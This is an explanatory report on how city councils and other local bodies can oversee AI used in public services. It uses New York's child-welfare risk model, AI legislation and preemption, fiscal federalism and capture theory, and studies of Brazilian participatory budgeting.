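# Can local democratic institutions direct the oversight of AI in public services?

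## What cities decide about AI, and what directing its oversight requires

City governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank child-welfare cases, check benefit claims, answer residents' questions and support policing. Overseeing AI means finding out which systems a public body uses, judging their effects, and having them changed or stopped where needed. Courts, national regulators, journalists and academics do parts of this work. A local democratic institution is an elected council or mayor, or a body that answers to them or to residents, such as a city auditor or an advisory board. How much of the oversight such an institution can direct depends on what the law lets it decide and what it has the money and staff to find out.

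### A model that ranks child-welfare investigations

The Administration for Children's Services (ACS), New York City's child-welfare agency, conducts about 50,000 abuse and neglect investigations a year. Its quality assurance unit has the staff to check about 3,000 of them while they are still open. Since May 2018, ACS has used a machine-learning model to pick those cases. ACS describes the model in the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a yearly list that city law requires agencies to contribute to.

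On day 10 of an investigation, the model estimates the likelihood, for each child in the case, that investigators will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The case receives the score of its highest-scoring child. ACS ranks the open cases by score and sends those at the top of the list to reviewers. Neither the reviewers nor the staff investigating the family see the scores. If the reviewers find gaps in required documentation or practice, they raise them with the field office and make sure that it closes them. ACS built the model without a vendor and trained the current version on about 815,000 records from investigations between 2012 and 2022.

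The model predicts a finding by the agency, which is not quite the same as harm to a child. Abuse that nobody reports never enters the records. A family that often comes to the agency's notice has more chances of a substantiated allegation, whatever happens at home.

The scoring model described in the documents behind The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the length in minutes of calls about the child. Race was not a variable, but according to one document, geography might act as a partial proxy for it. ACS's own technical audit found that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases". The Markup dates the training cases to 2013 and 2014, which does not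 match the city's list, probably because ACS has since retrained the model.

The same audit found that the model's predictions about hundreds of cases were more likely to be wrong than right, but that it picked out past cases of severe harm more accurately than the criteria ACS had used before, such as whether the child was under one year old. These findings can both be true when the outcome is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 50,000 investigations precede severe harm, and that the model selects 3,000 cases, including 500 of those 1,000. Five out of six selections are then false alarms, but selecting 3,000 cases at random would catch only about 60 of the 1,000, so the model is still far better than chance. Whether that is good enough depends on how a false alarm affects a family.

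According to the city's list, the model is used only to choose cases for review, not to support any other decision about services or interventions. But The Markup reports that after a review, a senior specialist may direct investigators to take steps they might otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing relatives or consulting the agency's lawyers. So the software makes no direct decision about a family, but it determines which families get a second, closer review.

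An ACS spokeswoman told The Markup that the agency had not studied how the extra review affects the outcome of a case, including whether a child is removed from the home, and that an experiment was not feasible. Analysts could instead compare outcomes for cases ranked just above and just below the cut-off, which may partly substitute for an experiment. These cases should be similar, but only those above the cut-off get the review.

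Hardly anyone outside the agency could have asked for such a study. ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its caseworkers when the model flags a case. A director at Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, told The Markup that nothing in the case files lawyers receive points to such tools. ACS had earlier refused a public-records request for its predictive algorithm, saying that disclosure could endanger someone's life or safety. The Markup did obtain the internal audit through a records request. Several lawyers and advocates who work on child welfare in the city first heard of the model from The Markup's reporter.

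### Who may decide what

Staff at ACS chose the outcome to predict, the data to use and the people who would see the scores. The figure of 3,000 reflects how many cases the reviewers have time to read, so whoever sets the agency's budget influences it. A local institution could in principle make or overrule any of these choices, but different bodies hold the powers to do so.

In New York the city council passes local laws, adopts the yearly budget, and can hold hearings and compel witnesses to attend. The mayor appoints the heads of most agencies, including ACS, proposes the budget, and can give agencies orders without waiting for a law. The mayor can also veto local laws, but the council can override a veto by a two-thirds vote. The agencies choose and run the systems, so most decisions about AI are made inside an agency as management decisions and reach elected officials only through a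 law, a budget request or a scandal. Other cities divide the work differently, and in many smaller American cities the council hires a professional manager to run the departments.

Other bodies have narrower powers. A city auditor (in New York, the elected comptroller) can examine an agency's records and publish findings, but the agency usually decides whether to act on the recommendations. An advisory board of residents or experts can review a proposal and object to it, but the objection has legal force only where an ordinance grants it. Participatory budgeting is a yearly process in which residents propose projects and decide how to spend part of a public budget, but it does not give them a say over how an agency runs its software.

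### The city as user and the city as regulator

All of this is about cities as users of AI. A city can also try to regulate private firms that sell or use AI within its borders, but it does not employ these firms and usually does not pay them.

New York's council took up that role on 5 October 2026, when all its members sat as one committee to examine the risks of AI. The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. The city described it as the first of its kind in the world, CBS News reported in *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to appear under oath, as Stan (2026) reported in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, and the council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceX missed the hearing but testified at a later meeting, as CBS News reported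 in *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026). A city council can therefore get some of the largest AI developers to answer questions in public.

The council was considering ten bills. According to Chen (2026) in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, the lead bill would stop a company from advertising, selling or using an AI system in the city until an outside party had validated it. The system would also need a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut it down. Others would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines recovered from AI companies, and let residents sue when a company's weak safeguards lead to malicious use. Two of the measures Chen listed cover the city's own use of AI. One would give city contractors 24 hours to notify the city of a safety incident involving AI, and the other would make agencies disclose how the technology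 is affecting their staff.

Both roles also came up in the testimony. Jumaane Williams, the public advocate, who is elected to act as a watchdog over city government, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist most. His prepared statement, in *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (2026), also called for greater oversight of the city's contracts with vendors. The city officials on Chen's witness list came from the technology office, the consumer and worker protection department and the emergency management office. The list did not include ACS, where software ranks child-welfare cases. A council can question the makers of the most advanced models without learning anything about the software its own city uses.

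### Five powers

A local institution needs five powers to direct oversight of the AI systems a city uses. Each power produces evidence that an outsider can look for, and each has a weaker version that can be mistaken for it.

| Power | What the institution can do | Observable sign | What falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Find out which AI systems the city uses, and for what | A complete list that someone outside the agencies has compared with contracts and spending | A list of whatever the agencies chose to report |
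| Funding | Pay for people to examine the systems | A funded post or a paid audit | A legal duty with no staff behind it |
| Setting terms | Impose conditions on a system before or during its use | A binding standard, with a consequence for breaking it | Principles and voluntary guidance |
| Stopping or changing | End or alter a system, even if the agency objects | A cancelled or altered system, and a record of who forced the decision | A system that the agency dropped for its own reasons |
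| Checking | Confirm that the agency has done what the institution decided | A repair that someone other than the agency has verified | The agency's own statement that it has fixed the problem |

The child-welfare model shows how uneven knowledge, money and terms can be. The public has some knowledge of the model because anyone can now read a description of it, but ACS wrote that description and it does not set out the variables. There was money to examine the model, since the agency's own staff did the technical audit, but no outside body controlled that money. On terms, The Markup reports that Councilmember Jennifer Gutiérrez had proposed a bill to create external teams to oversee how agencies deploy automated tools. None of the published accounts describes an elected body ordering a change to the model or verifying one.

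Governments sometimes stop using such systems. California spent three years piloting a tool to prioritise calls about child abuse and then moved away from it, and a state report concluded that the tool would not keep children safer and could increase racial bias. California was judging its own pilot, but a local cancellation is harder to interpret because a council, an agency, a vendor and a lawsuit may all have contributed to it, and the cancellation alone does not show which of them mattered.

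The powers also depend on one another, but only partly. A council needs to know that a system exists before it can write sensible conditions for it, but it can cut a department's budget without understanding the department's software, and it can order an audit to learn what it should have asked.

### Legal limits in the United States

The US Constitution does not mention cities, and they hold only the powers their states give them. Some states read those grants narrowly and let a city do only what state law authorises. Others grant home rule, a general authority over local affairs. New York's constitution grants home rule by letting a city legislate on its own "property, affairs or government" as long as the local law is consistent with the state's general laws.

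A state or national government can preempt, or override, even a home-rule city's laws. A state legislature can do this expressly. A court can also find that a local law conflicts with state law, or that the state has regulated a subject so fully that it has left no room for local law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, expressly overrides local ordinances and rules on the use of AI systems. Its broad wording raises doubt about whether a Texas council may still bind its own departments by ordinance, although the council still controls their budgets and contracts. A city is generally less vulnerable to preemption when it governs its own agencies than when it regulates companies that do business across the state.

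The federal government has so far made a similar distinction. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instructed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told federal agencies to consider grant conditions related to those laws. It also ordered advisers to draft a federal statute that would preempt state AI laws, with an exception for "State government procurement and use of AI". The order applies that exception only to the draft statute, not to the task force's lawsuits, and does not mention cities.

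The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which set out the recommendations to Congress in March, kept the exception and widened its wording to cover a state's own use of AI in services such as law enforcement and public education. Cities provide many of those services under powers granted by the state, so the exception plausibly covers them too, though the text does not make this explicit.

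The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 to set a single national standard on catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would apply to cities as well as states, barring any "State or political subdivision" from placing new duties on AI developers over the catastrophic risks of the most advanced models, as the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. The ban would cover rules on risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but not rules for organisations that deploy AI or state procurement rules.

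Under that wording, the New York council's lead bill would run into difficulty wherever it required developers of advanced models to undergo outside validation. The city would have much more room to set terms for its own agencies and contractors.

None of this was law at the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed a year of federal attempts and found an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute. In a revised summary on 19 November, Trahan called for federal rules to set a minimum, so that more protective state laws would stand. The outlet expected the new Democratic House to take up the rewritten bill in January 2027.

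### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 directly regulates European cities' own use of AI. It distinguishes the provider of a system, which develops it, from the deployer, which uses it. A city that buys software is normally a deployer, but one that builds its own model, as ACS did, would also be a provider, with heavier duties of design, testing and documentation.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring. Its main duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and several police uses. The list does not name tools that select child-welfare investigations for internal review, so a city with one would have to argue about whether it counts as high-risk.

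A public body that uses a high-risk system must monitor how it works, keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it. The body must tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them, which ACS does not do for the families it ranks. Before first using the system, the body must in most cases assess its effects on fundamental rights and send the results to a national authority. It must also register its use of the system in an EU database, but the part that covers police systems is closed to the public.

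The Act as passed set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses on the list. The duties already apply to cities unless that amendment has passed, in which case they may be a year away. Systems that public authorities were already using when the duties began have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then.

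National authorities enforce the Act, which gives city councils no new power to stop an AI system. A council can still ask its own administration for the system's rights assessment and registration entry. New York's councillors would have to pass a local law to require such documents.

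## Theoretical arguments for and against local control

American cities have considerable legal room to set terms for the AI systems their own agencies use. Whether a city is the right level of government to do so is a question for fiscal federalism, the field of economics that studies how to divide public tasks and taxes among levels of government. Economists developed most of the theory with parks, schools and pollution in mind, so it needs some adapting to apply to software.

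### The decentralisation theorem

The standard argument for local control is the decentralisation theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates published in 1972. It concerns public goods, meaning services that all the residents of an area share. The theorem assumes that the benefits of a service stay inside the area that provides it, that a local government can provide any given amount as cheaply as a central one, that each local government chooses the amount that suits its residents best, and that the central government provides the same amount everywhere. Under these assumptions, residents do at least as well with local provision as with a uniform level, and better when areas want different amounts.

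In a hypothetical example, cities A and B can each buy reviews of their AI systems for $20,000 per review. A's agencies depend heavily on software, and its residents together value the first review at $95,000 and each further one at $10,000 less than the one before. A gains most by buying eight, because the eighth is worth $25,000 and a ninth would be worth only $15,000. B's residents together value the first review at $55,000, with the same decline, so B gains most by buying four.

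If a central government has to set one number for both cities, the best choice is six. A then misses two reviews worth more than they cost, B pays for two worth less than they cost, and each city loses $20,000 of net benefit. Together they gain $360,000, compared with $400,000 if each chooses for itself. There would be no loss from a uniform rule if both cities wanted the same number.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of uniformity, because a central government that knew what each city wanted could order eight reviews in one and four in the other. The theorem applies only if something prevents this, such as poor information about local wishes or a legal duty to treat places alike. The EU AI Act comes fairly close to the uniform case, since a small town and a capital city that use the same high-risk system have largely the same duties.

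Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, knew of only one study that had measured the loss from a uniform environmental standard. In that study, Terry Dinan, Maureen Cropper and Paul Portney examined federal limits on certain contaminants in American drinking water. Treating water costs far more per household in a small system than in a large one. Households on the smallest systems lost $650 or more a year under the uniform standard, and benefits exceeded costs only in the very largest systems. This supports letting towns decide, but the best decision for the smaller systems was not to treat the water for those contaminants. A small city that weighed costs and benefits correctly might likewise decide not to examine its software.

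Local choice is also useful only if cities want different things and have the money to act on their preferences. Garcia-Milà, McGuire and Oates (2017), in *Strength in Diversity?*, attribute the great variety among American states largely to their power to levy their own taxes. They compare Ohio, which guarantees each school district a minimum and lets it tax itself to spend more, with Michigan, which pays equal grants per pupil and tightly limits local top-ups for running costs. Spending per pupil varies less in Michigan. But variety alone does not prove that residents get what they prefer, because a poor city may buy four reviews of its AI systems when it wanted eight. Local preferences are also not necessarily becoming more different. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, cite a study by Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf which found that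 American communities had grown more alike in their taxes, spending and population.

### Local knowledge and learning from experiments

A city may also know things that a national regulator does not. *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (Fung, 2006) cites the philosopher John Dewey's comparison that the wearer of a shoe knows better than the shoemaker where it pinches. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), an essay about federal anti-poverty and renewal programmes in American cities, gives an example from Denver. Planners assumed that poor residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that the storekeepers also gave credit, offered advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

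Fung found something similar in Chicago, where from 1994 residents of 280 police beats met regularly with their officers. Residents often set priorities that the police would not have chosen. They could also watch parks and drug houses more closely than thinly spread officers could. The meetings worked well where the police department and community organisations supported them.

Local knowledge of this kind is relevant to assessing AI. The child-welfare model at New York's ACS used the length of phone calls about a child as one variable, and a caseworker could probably explain why some of those calls run long. A caseworker is much less able to say how often the model errs, because that takes data and statistics. Local knowledge also doesn't help an assessor if the people who have it don't know about the system, and several of the city's child-welfare lawyers had never heard of it.

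Cities that try different rules can also learn from one another, an idea known as laboratory federalism. Oates's example is emissions trading, in which polluters buy and sell permits. American states tried it in the 1970s and 1980s and discovered some of its pitfalls. Oates doubted that Congress would have set up national trading in sulphur permits in 1990 without that experience. The states' trials were useful because others could see the results, so cities would learn little from one another's AI rules if none of them recorded what happened to the people affected.

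### Fixed costs and shared vendors

The decentralisation theorem assumes that a city can do the work as cheaply as a national body. This is doubtful for AI oversight, because a pre-deployment assessment (a review of a system's risks before an agency starts to use it) involves much the same documents and tests whether the system serves a town or a metropolis. If the assessment costs F and the city has N residents, the cost per resident is F/N, which is higher in smaller cities.

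When k cities of the same size use the same product and share one assessment, the cost per resident falls to F/(kN). But the same software can behave differently with local data, a different cut-off score or less experienced staff, so each city usually needs a local check too. If that check costs L, the cost per resident becomes (F/k + L)/N. The figures below are invented and assume that F is $200,000 and that L is $20,000 where cities share.

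| Who pays | Cost per resident |
|---|---|
| One city of 8 million | 2.5 cents |
| One city of 200,000 | $1 |
| One town of 20,000 | $10 |
| 40 towns of 20,000, sharing one assessment with no local checks | 25 cents |
| The same 40 towns, each adding a local check | $1.25 |

If an assessment is worth $2 to the average resident, a city acting alone needs more than 100,000 people to justify it. For the towns in the last row, the assessment is worth its cost only because they share. Adding more towns would save them very little, since the local check alone costs $1 per resident. Cities also can't share the assessment of a system that only one of them uses, such as the model ACS built for itself, though a city as large as New York hardly needs to.

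Forty towns still have to agree on who commissions the work and what it should cover. Cooperation between governments has a mixed record in environmental policy. Oates describes the Delaware River Basin Commission, which four states and the federal government set up in 1961, as a clear failure because the parties never put aside their own interests. The states around Chesapeake Bay did better after a voluntary agreement in 1987, with visible improvements in water quality. Cities that share a software vendor do not have to be neighbours, so they have more partners to choose from but may have no history of working together.

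A national body could instead carry out the part of the assessment that is common to all cities and leave the decision to each city. Oates answers the objection that local governments lack expertise by proposing that a central agency supply research, guidance and a menu of possible standards from which local officials choose. The national body then gathers the knowledge, and cities set the terms. This arrangement fails if the national body never examines the products that cities buy.

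Differing local standards can also raise vendors' costs. Oates points out that carmakers could not cheaply build 50 versions of a car for 50 states, though two sets of standards might be workable, as when California required cleaner cars than the rest of the country. A software company may likewise refuse to alter a product for one small customer, but a group of cities with a common standard would have more bargaining power.

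### Benefits and harms that cross city borders

In economics, a spillover is a benefit or cost that one area's public goods bring to people in another. Oates distinguishes three cases of pollution. Greenhouse gases have the same effect wherever they come from, so a single city can do almost nothing to reduce its own exposure. Drinking water quality is almost entirely a local matter. Most air and water pollution lies in between, harming both the place that produces it and its neighbours.

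Some benefits of AI oversight are local, some are global, and some are shared among cities. If a welfare office's software wrongly flags a claim as fraudulent, the harm falls mainly on a resident of that city. A catastrophe caused by an advanced model could reach people everywhere. The findings of a product assessment can benefit every city that uses the product, including cities that paid nothing for the assessment.

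Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assessment costs $200,000 and is worth $120,000 to the city's own residents and $180,000 to people in other cities. The total benefit of $300,000 exceeds the cost, but a council that counts only its own residents would turn the assessment down. The usual remedy is a matching grant, in which a central government pays a set share of local spending. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the share should be larger where spillovers are larger. Here 60 per cent of the benefit goes to people outside the city. A grant covering 60 per cent of the cost would leave the city paying $80,000, which is less than the $120,000 benefit to its residents, so the council would agree.

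Without such grants, both local and central provision are imperfect. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which local provision is better when spillovers are weak, because the benefits of tailoring services to each area outweigh the losses from underprovision. Central provision is better when spillovers are strong. However, *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* shows that where local governments already spend more than the centre would, stronger spillovers can make local control more attractive, because residents also benefit from their neighbours' higher spending.

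Another worry is that cities will compete for business by lowering their standards, a so-called race to the bottom. In a survey that Oates cites, about 88 per cent of officials at state environmental agencies told the legal scholar Kirsten Engel that concern over where industry locates affected their decisions, but Oates thought the wider evidence gave little support for such a race. The worry applies mainly to cities that regulate private AI companies. A city that demands test results for the software it uses to administer benefits risks losing a bidder, which is a smaller threat than losing an employer.

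### Capture by organised interests

The argument so far has assumed that governments try to serve their residents. But an oversight body can be captured, meaning steered towards the interests of those it oversees or of a well-organised minority. The classic account is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

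Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can grant subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Political parties need votes and money, and an industry with a great deal at stake will supply both. Most of the people who bear the cost supply neither, because each loses too little to study the matter or change their vote over it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the country $5 billion or more a year, or about $25 per person.

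Stigler's own statistical evidence was modest. As he expected, American states in the early 1930s set looser weight limits on lorries where lorries posed less of a threat to railways. But when he tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. A retrospective in ProMarket fifty years later judged that he had overclaimed. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that rules that improve safety on balance can still favour large firms, because small ones struggle with the fixed cost of compliance.

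The same could happen with AI assessments if vendors have to pay for them. A $200,000 assessment would add $2,000 to each contract for a vendor with 100 city customers and $100,000 to each for a newcomer with two. An established vendor might therefore support a strict-looking rule. The agency that uses the software is also an organised interest, since it has caseloads to manage and past choices to defend.

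Stigler thought that people have somewhat more reason to learn about local schools than about a whole state's school system, which would make local government harder for powerful interests to capture. An older view, dating back to James Madison, a framer of the US Constitution, is that small governments are easier to capture. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000) built a model to find out when each view is right, in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*.

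In their model, two parties compete for the votes of poor, middle-income and rich residents. Some voters in each class are informed and judge the parties partly on policy, while campaign spending sways the others. Better-off voters are more likely to be informed. A single lobby, funded by some of the rich, gives money to parties in return for favourable policies. Each party picks the policy that gives it the best chance of winning.

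Parties then act as though some residents carry more weight than others. A poor resident's weight is the share of poor people who are informed. A rich resident's weight is r + cxG, where r is the share of the rich who are informed, c the share who contribute to the lobby, x the effectiveness of campaign money and G the party's chance of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of the poor and 80 per cent of the rich are informed, and that c, x and G are each 0.5. A rich resident's weight is then 0.8 + 0.125, or about 0.93, roughly three times the poor resident's 0.3. If everyone were informed, campaign money would have no effect and all residents would count equally.

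Local and national capture come out the same when all districts are alike and swing together, and when voters are as well informed and the rich as well organised at both levels. Changing those conditions tips the balance:

- Local government is easier to capture if voters know less about it than about national politics, or if a small local elite can organise more easily than a large national one.
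- Cities that reliably vote for one party are at greater risk when the country as a whole is evenly divided. The lobby knows whom to pay, and G approaches 1.
- High inequality increases local capture because fewer voters are informed. In more equal districts, local government can be less captured than national government.
- Local capture falls if unpredictable local swings make the dominant party less certain to win, since its favour is then worth less to the lobby.

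Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that theory alone could not settle whether local or national government is more prone to capture. The lobby in their model consists of rich citizens, so applying the result to software vendors is an extrapolation, and the model does not include agencies. Its treatment of information applies most readily to AI oversight. In the model, organised interests have the most influence when few voters are informed, and very few residents know which AI systems their city uses.

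### Consultation and the power to decide

Giving residents a direct role is one possible defence against capture, but participation takes many forms. Arnstein arranged them as a ladder of eight rungs. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials use meetings to win people's support or correct their attitudes. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), residents receive information, give opinions or sit on advisory boards, but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give residents at least a share of the decision.

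Arnstein argues that partnership works best when residents' leaders answer to an organised community and have money to hire and fire their own experts. In Philadelphia, a residents' council obtained five of the eleven seats on the committee for the federal Model Cities renewal programme, and could veto plans before they reached the city council. It also had more than $20,000 a month for organisers, planners and other staff. Only about 15 of the programme's first 75 cities reached any significant sharing of power, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced it.

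Arnstein treated city hall as the holder of power in her ladder of citizen participation. With AI, an elected council can itself be on a low rung. If an agency describes a model to a council that has no expert of its own and no say over the contract, the agency is merely informing the council.

Fung objected that the ladder treats more control as always better, when consultation is sometimes the right role for the public. He described participation by who takes part, how they discuss and decide, and how much authority their conclusions carry. A typical public hearing is open to anyone, lets a few people speak and only advises officials. Participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil, was also open to anyone but gave residents direct authority over investment.

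Open meetings tend to attract wealthier and better-educated people. In Porto Alegre, however, the poor took part at higher rates, which Fung attributed to the subject matter, such as sewers and housing. A meeting on software audits might not draw the same people. Choosing participants by lot would give a more representative group, but they would still need time and expert help.

Participation may also do harm by making a decision that officials have already taken seem legitimate. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked hundreds of residents to raise their hands for or against items such as a health clinic, and presented this as participation in planning. The residents had not helped draw up the proposal. An agency could do the same with an AI system by inviting comments after signing the contract, and critics would then find it harder to object.

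The reply is that this danger depends on timing and authority. In Philadelphia, officials needed the community to endorse their application, which allowed residents to rewrite its rules on participation. Fung adds that advice can be enough when officials have only misjudged what the public wants, but that officials typically ignore it when existing arrangements benefit the powerful. An advisory board might therefore improve the wording of a chatbot's answers but fail to stop a system that the police department wants to keep. Arnstein acknowledged that control also has risks, including higher costs, opportunistic leaders and responsibility without enough money to succeed.

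### What the theories predict

If the decentralisation theorem describes AI oversight well, cities with their own money should adopt different rules, and those differences should reflect residents' preferences more than city budgets. Cities that copy a common template would gain little from local control. If laboratory federalism works, later laws should omit features that failed elsewhere.

The cost model implies that paid assessments and specialist staff will be concentrated in large cities, and that small cities will have them mainly where they share the work or receive outside money. It also implies that where cities can use each other's findings, they will wait for others to pay.

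Stigler's theory predicts that established vendors will support the requirements that burden their smaller rivals most and oppose conditions that threaten their contracts. Bardhan and Mookherjee's model implies that oversight will be weaker in cities where inequality is high, one party dominates or few voters follow local government. Arnstein's and Fung's work suggests that bodies with a veto, a budget and their own experts will change systems more often than advisory boards, especially when an agency resists.

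The cost model and the theory of capture could both explain why a small city has no AI oversight. Giving the city a free assessment is one way to tell which explanation applies. Officials would probably act on the findings if cost was the obstacle, whereas a captured government would leave them unused.

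## Statistical studies of participatory budgeting

Many cities have adopted participatory budgeting, and researchers have compared their spending with that of other cities to test whether giving residents control of money changes what a government does. One of the larger comparisons, *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality* (Gonçalves, 2014), found that Brazilian municipalities using the process spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health, and that infant mortality fell. The studies concern drains, clinics and schools, so they bear on AI oversight only by analogy.

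### How the process began and how it runs

Brazil's military dictatorship ended in 1985, and the constitution of 1988 gave municipalities more money and wider duties, including most primary health care. The Workers' Party, which had grown out of trade unions and neighbourhood associations, won the mayor's office in several major cities that year. According to *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* (Touchton and Wampler, 2014), the party's mayors gave residents a say over the budget partly to win the votes of the poor, who were not yet among its main supporters. Porto Alegre, a southern city of about 1.2 million people, began participatory budgeting in 1989 and became the model for other cities.

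The details vary from city to city, but Gonçalves describes a common yearly cycle. It starts with neighbourhood assemblies that any resident may attend. Officials report on the public works approved in earlier years, and residents list the investments they want. Those present then elect delegates, who draw up the priorities for each part of the city. In large cities the assemblies also elect councillors, who sit with officials on a citywide participatory council. The council ranks the requests, giving extra weight to projects that would serve many people and to areas that are poor or badly lack the service. The mayor sends the budget to the city legislature, which must approve it. Over the following year the delegates monitor the works and report faults or delays to the mayor.

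Brazilian budgets permit spending but do not require it, so a mayor can leave a listed project unbuilt. The list still gives residents a public promise they can cite. The budgeting cycle therefore gives them some power over funding and checking, as long as the mayor chooses to continue it.

Fewer than 1,000 people took part in Porto Alegre's participatory budgeting in its first two years. Attendance rose to 8,000 in 1992, once the city started to build what residents asked for, and passed 20,000 a year around 2000. In every year but one from 1992 to 2004, the top request was for sanitation, street paving or housing. The process has since spread to at least 11,000 municipalities on six continents, according to *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China* (Wu, Mai and colleagues, 2024).

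### Brazilian cities with and without the process

Brazilian mayors decide whether to adopt participatory budgeting, and their successors can drop it. At the start of the 1990s, the municipalities that adopted it were on average richer, more urban and better educated than the rest. Researchers who compared the two groups directly would mistake advantages the adopters already had for effects of participatory budgeting, an error known as selection bias.

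In a hypothetical comparison, a city that adopts participatory budgeting raises health's share of its budget from 15 to 22 per cent, while a city that does not adopt it raises the share from 12 to 17 per cent. The adopter finishes five percentage points ahead but started three ahead, so only two points could be attributed to the process. Researchers can make this correction if they have figures for several years. But if a new mayor introduced participatory budgeting and wanted to spend more on health anyway, the two points include the effect of the mayor's preference, which the correction does not remove.

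*Voice, Votes, and Resources* (Boulding and Wampler, 2010) compared Brazil's 220 largest cities. Those with participatory budgeting spent a slightly higher share of their budgets on health and education, but there was little evidence that this improved measurable outcomes. The data covered 1991 to 2000, when most of the programmes were new.

Gonçalves used a much larger sample. Many municipalities split during the period, so the analysis follows 3,650 areas with constant boundaries from 1990 to 2004. Participatory budgeting was in use in 228 of them at some point. The main equation is:

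yᵢₜ = aᵢ + cₜ + b·PBᵢₜ + d·Xᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the share of area i's budget that goes to health and sanitation in year t. PBᵢₜ is normally 1 if the area uses participatory budgeting that year and 0 if it does not, and b is the effect of participatory budgeting on the budget share. aᵢ accounts for lasting features of the area, such as its geography, and cₜ accounts for whatever affected all of Brazil that year. Xᵢₜ stands for the mayor's party, the size of the budget and trends within each state, and eᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder.

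The term cₜ matters because the share of spending on health and sanitation rose from 13 to 23 per cent across all Brazilian municipalities over the period. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of participatory budgeting.

Gonçalves estimated b at 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance. The usual margin of uncertainty is about two standard errors either side, here 2.3 to 4.3 points. Total spending per resident did not change, so the money came from other services, mainly housing, education and administration. Gonçalves then repeated the analysis with stricter comparisons.

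| Comparison | Change in health and sanitation share, in percentage points (standard error) | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 infants |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,650 areas | +3.3 (0.5) | about −2 |
| Adopters and non-adopters with similar incomes | +2.0 (0.6) | about −1 |
| Adopters and non-adopters with similar education | +1.9 (0.5) | about −1 |
| Adopters only, before and after adoption | +1.2 (0.5) | about −1 |

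The effect on spending shrinks but does not disappear as the groups become more alike, which suggests that part of the first estimate reflected existing differences between places that adopt participatory budgeting and places that don't. The evidence on infant deaths is weaker. In the three stricter comparisons, the fall is significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone could produce an estimate this far from zero in up to one sample in ten.

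Some of the extra money recorded under health and sanitation may have gone on roads, which do much less for infants than clean water does. Municipalities often pave a street when they lay its sewers, and they usually record the paving under that heading.

A given increase in the share of the budget spent on health and sanitation was associated with a larger fall in infant deaths in cities that used participatory budgeting. Gonçalves attributes this partly to residents monitoring the projects more closely. That is plausible, since delegates were responsible for reporting faults, but well-run cities may simply be more likely both to adopt participatory budgeting and to spend money well.

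Touchton and Wampler studied all 253 municipalities with at least 100,000 residents, from 1989 to 2008. They matched each year in which a city used participatory budgeting with a year in which a city of similar size, wealth, politics and region did not. Cities with participatory budgeting spent about 6 per cent more per resident on health and sanitation, and their infant mortality was about 11 per cent lower. The standard error of the mortality estimate was about a third of the estimate, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

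The results depended heavily on how long a city had used participatory budgeting. Cities that had used it for less than four years did not spend significantly more on health and sanitation than cities that had never used it. Cities that had used it for eight years or more spent 23 per cent more on these services than cities without it, and their infant mortality was 19 per cent lower than in cities that had used it for less than four years.

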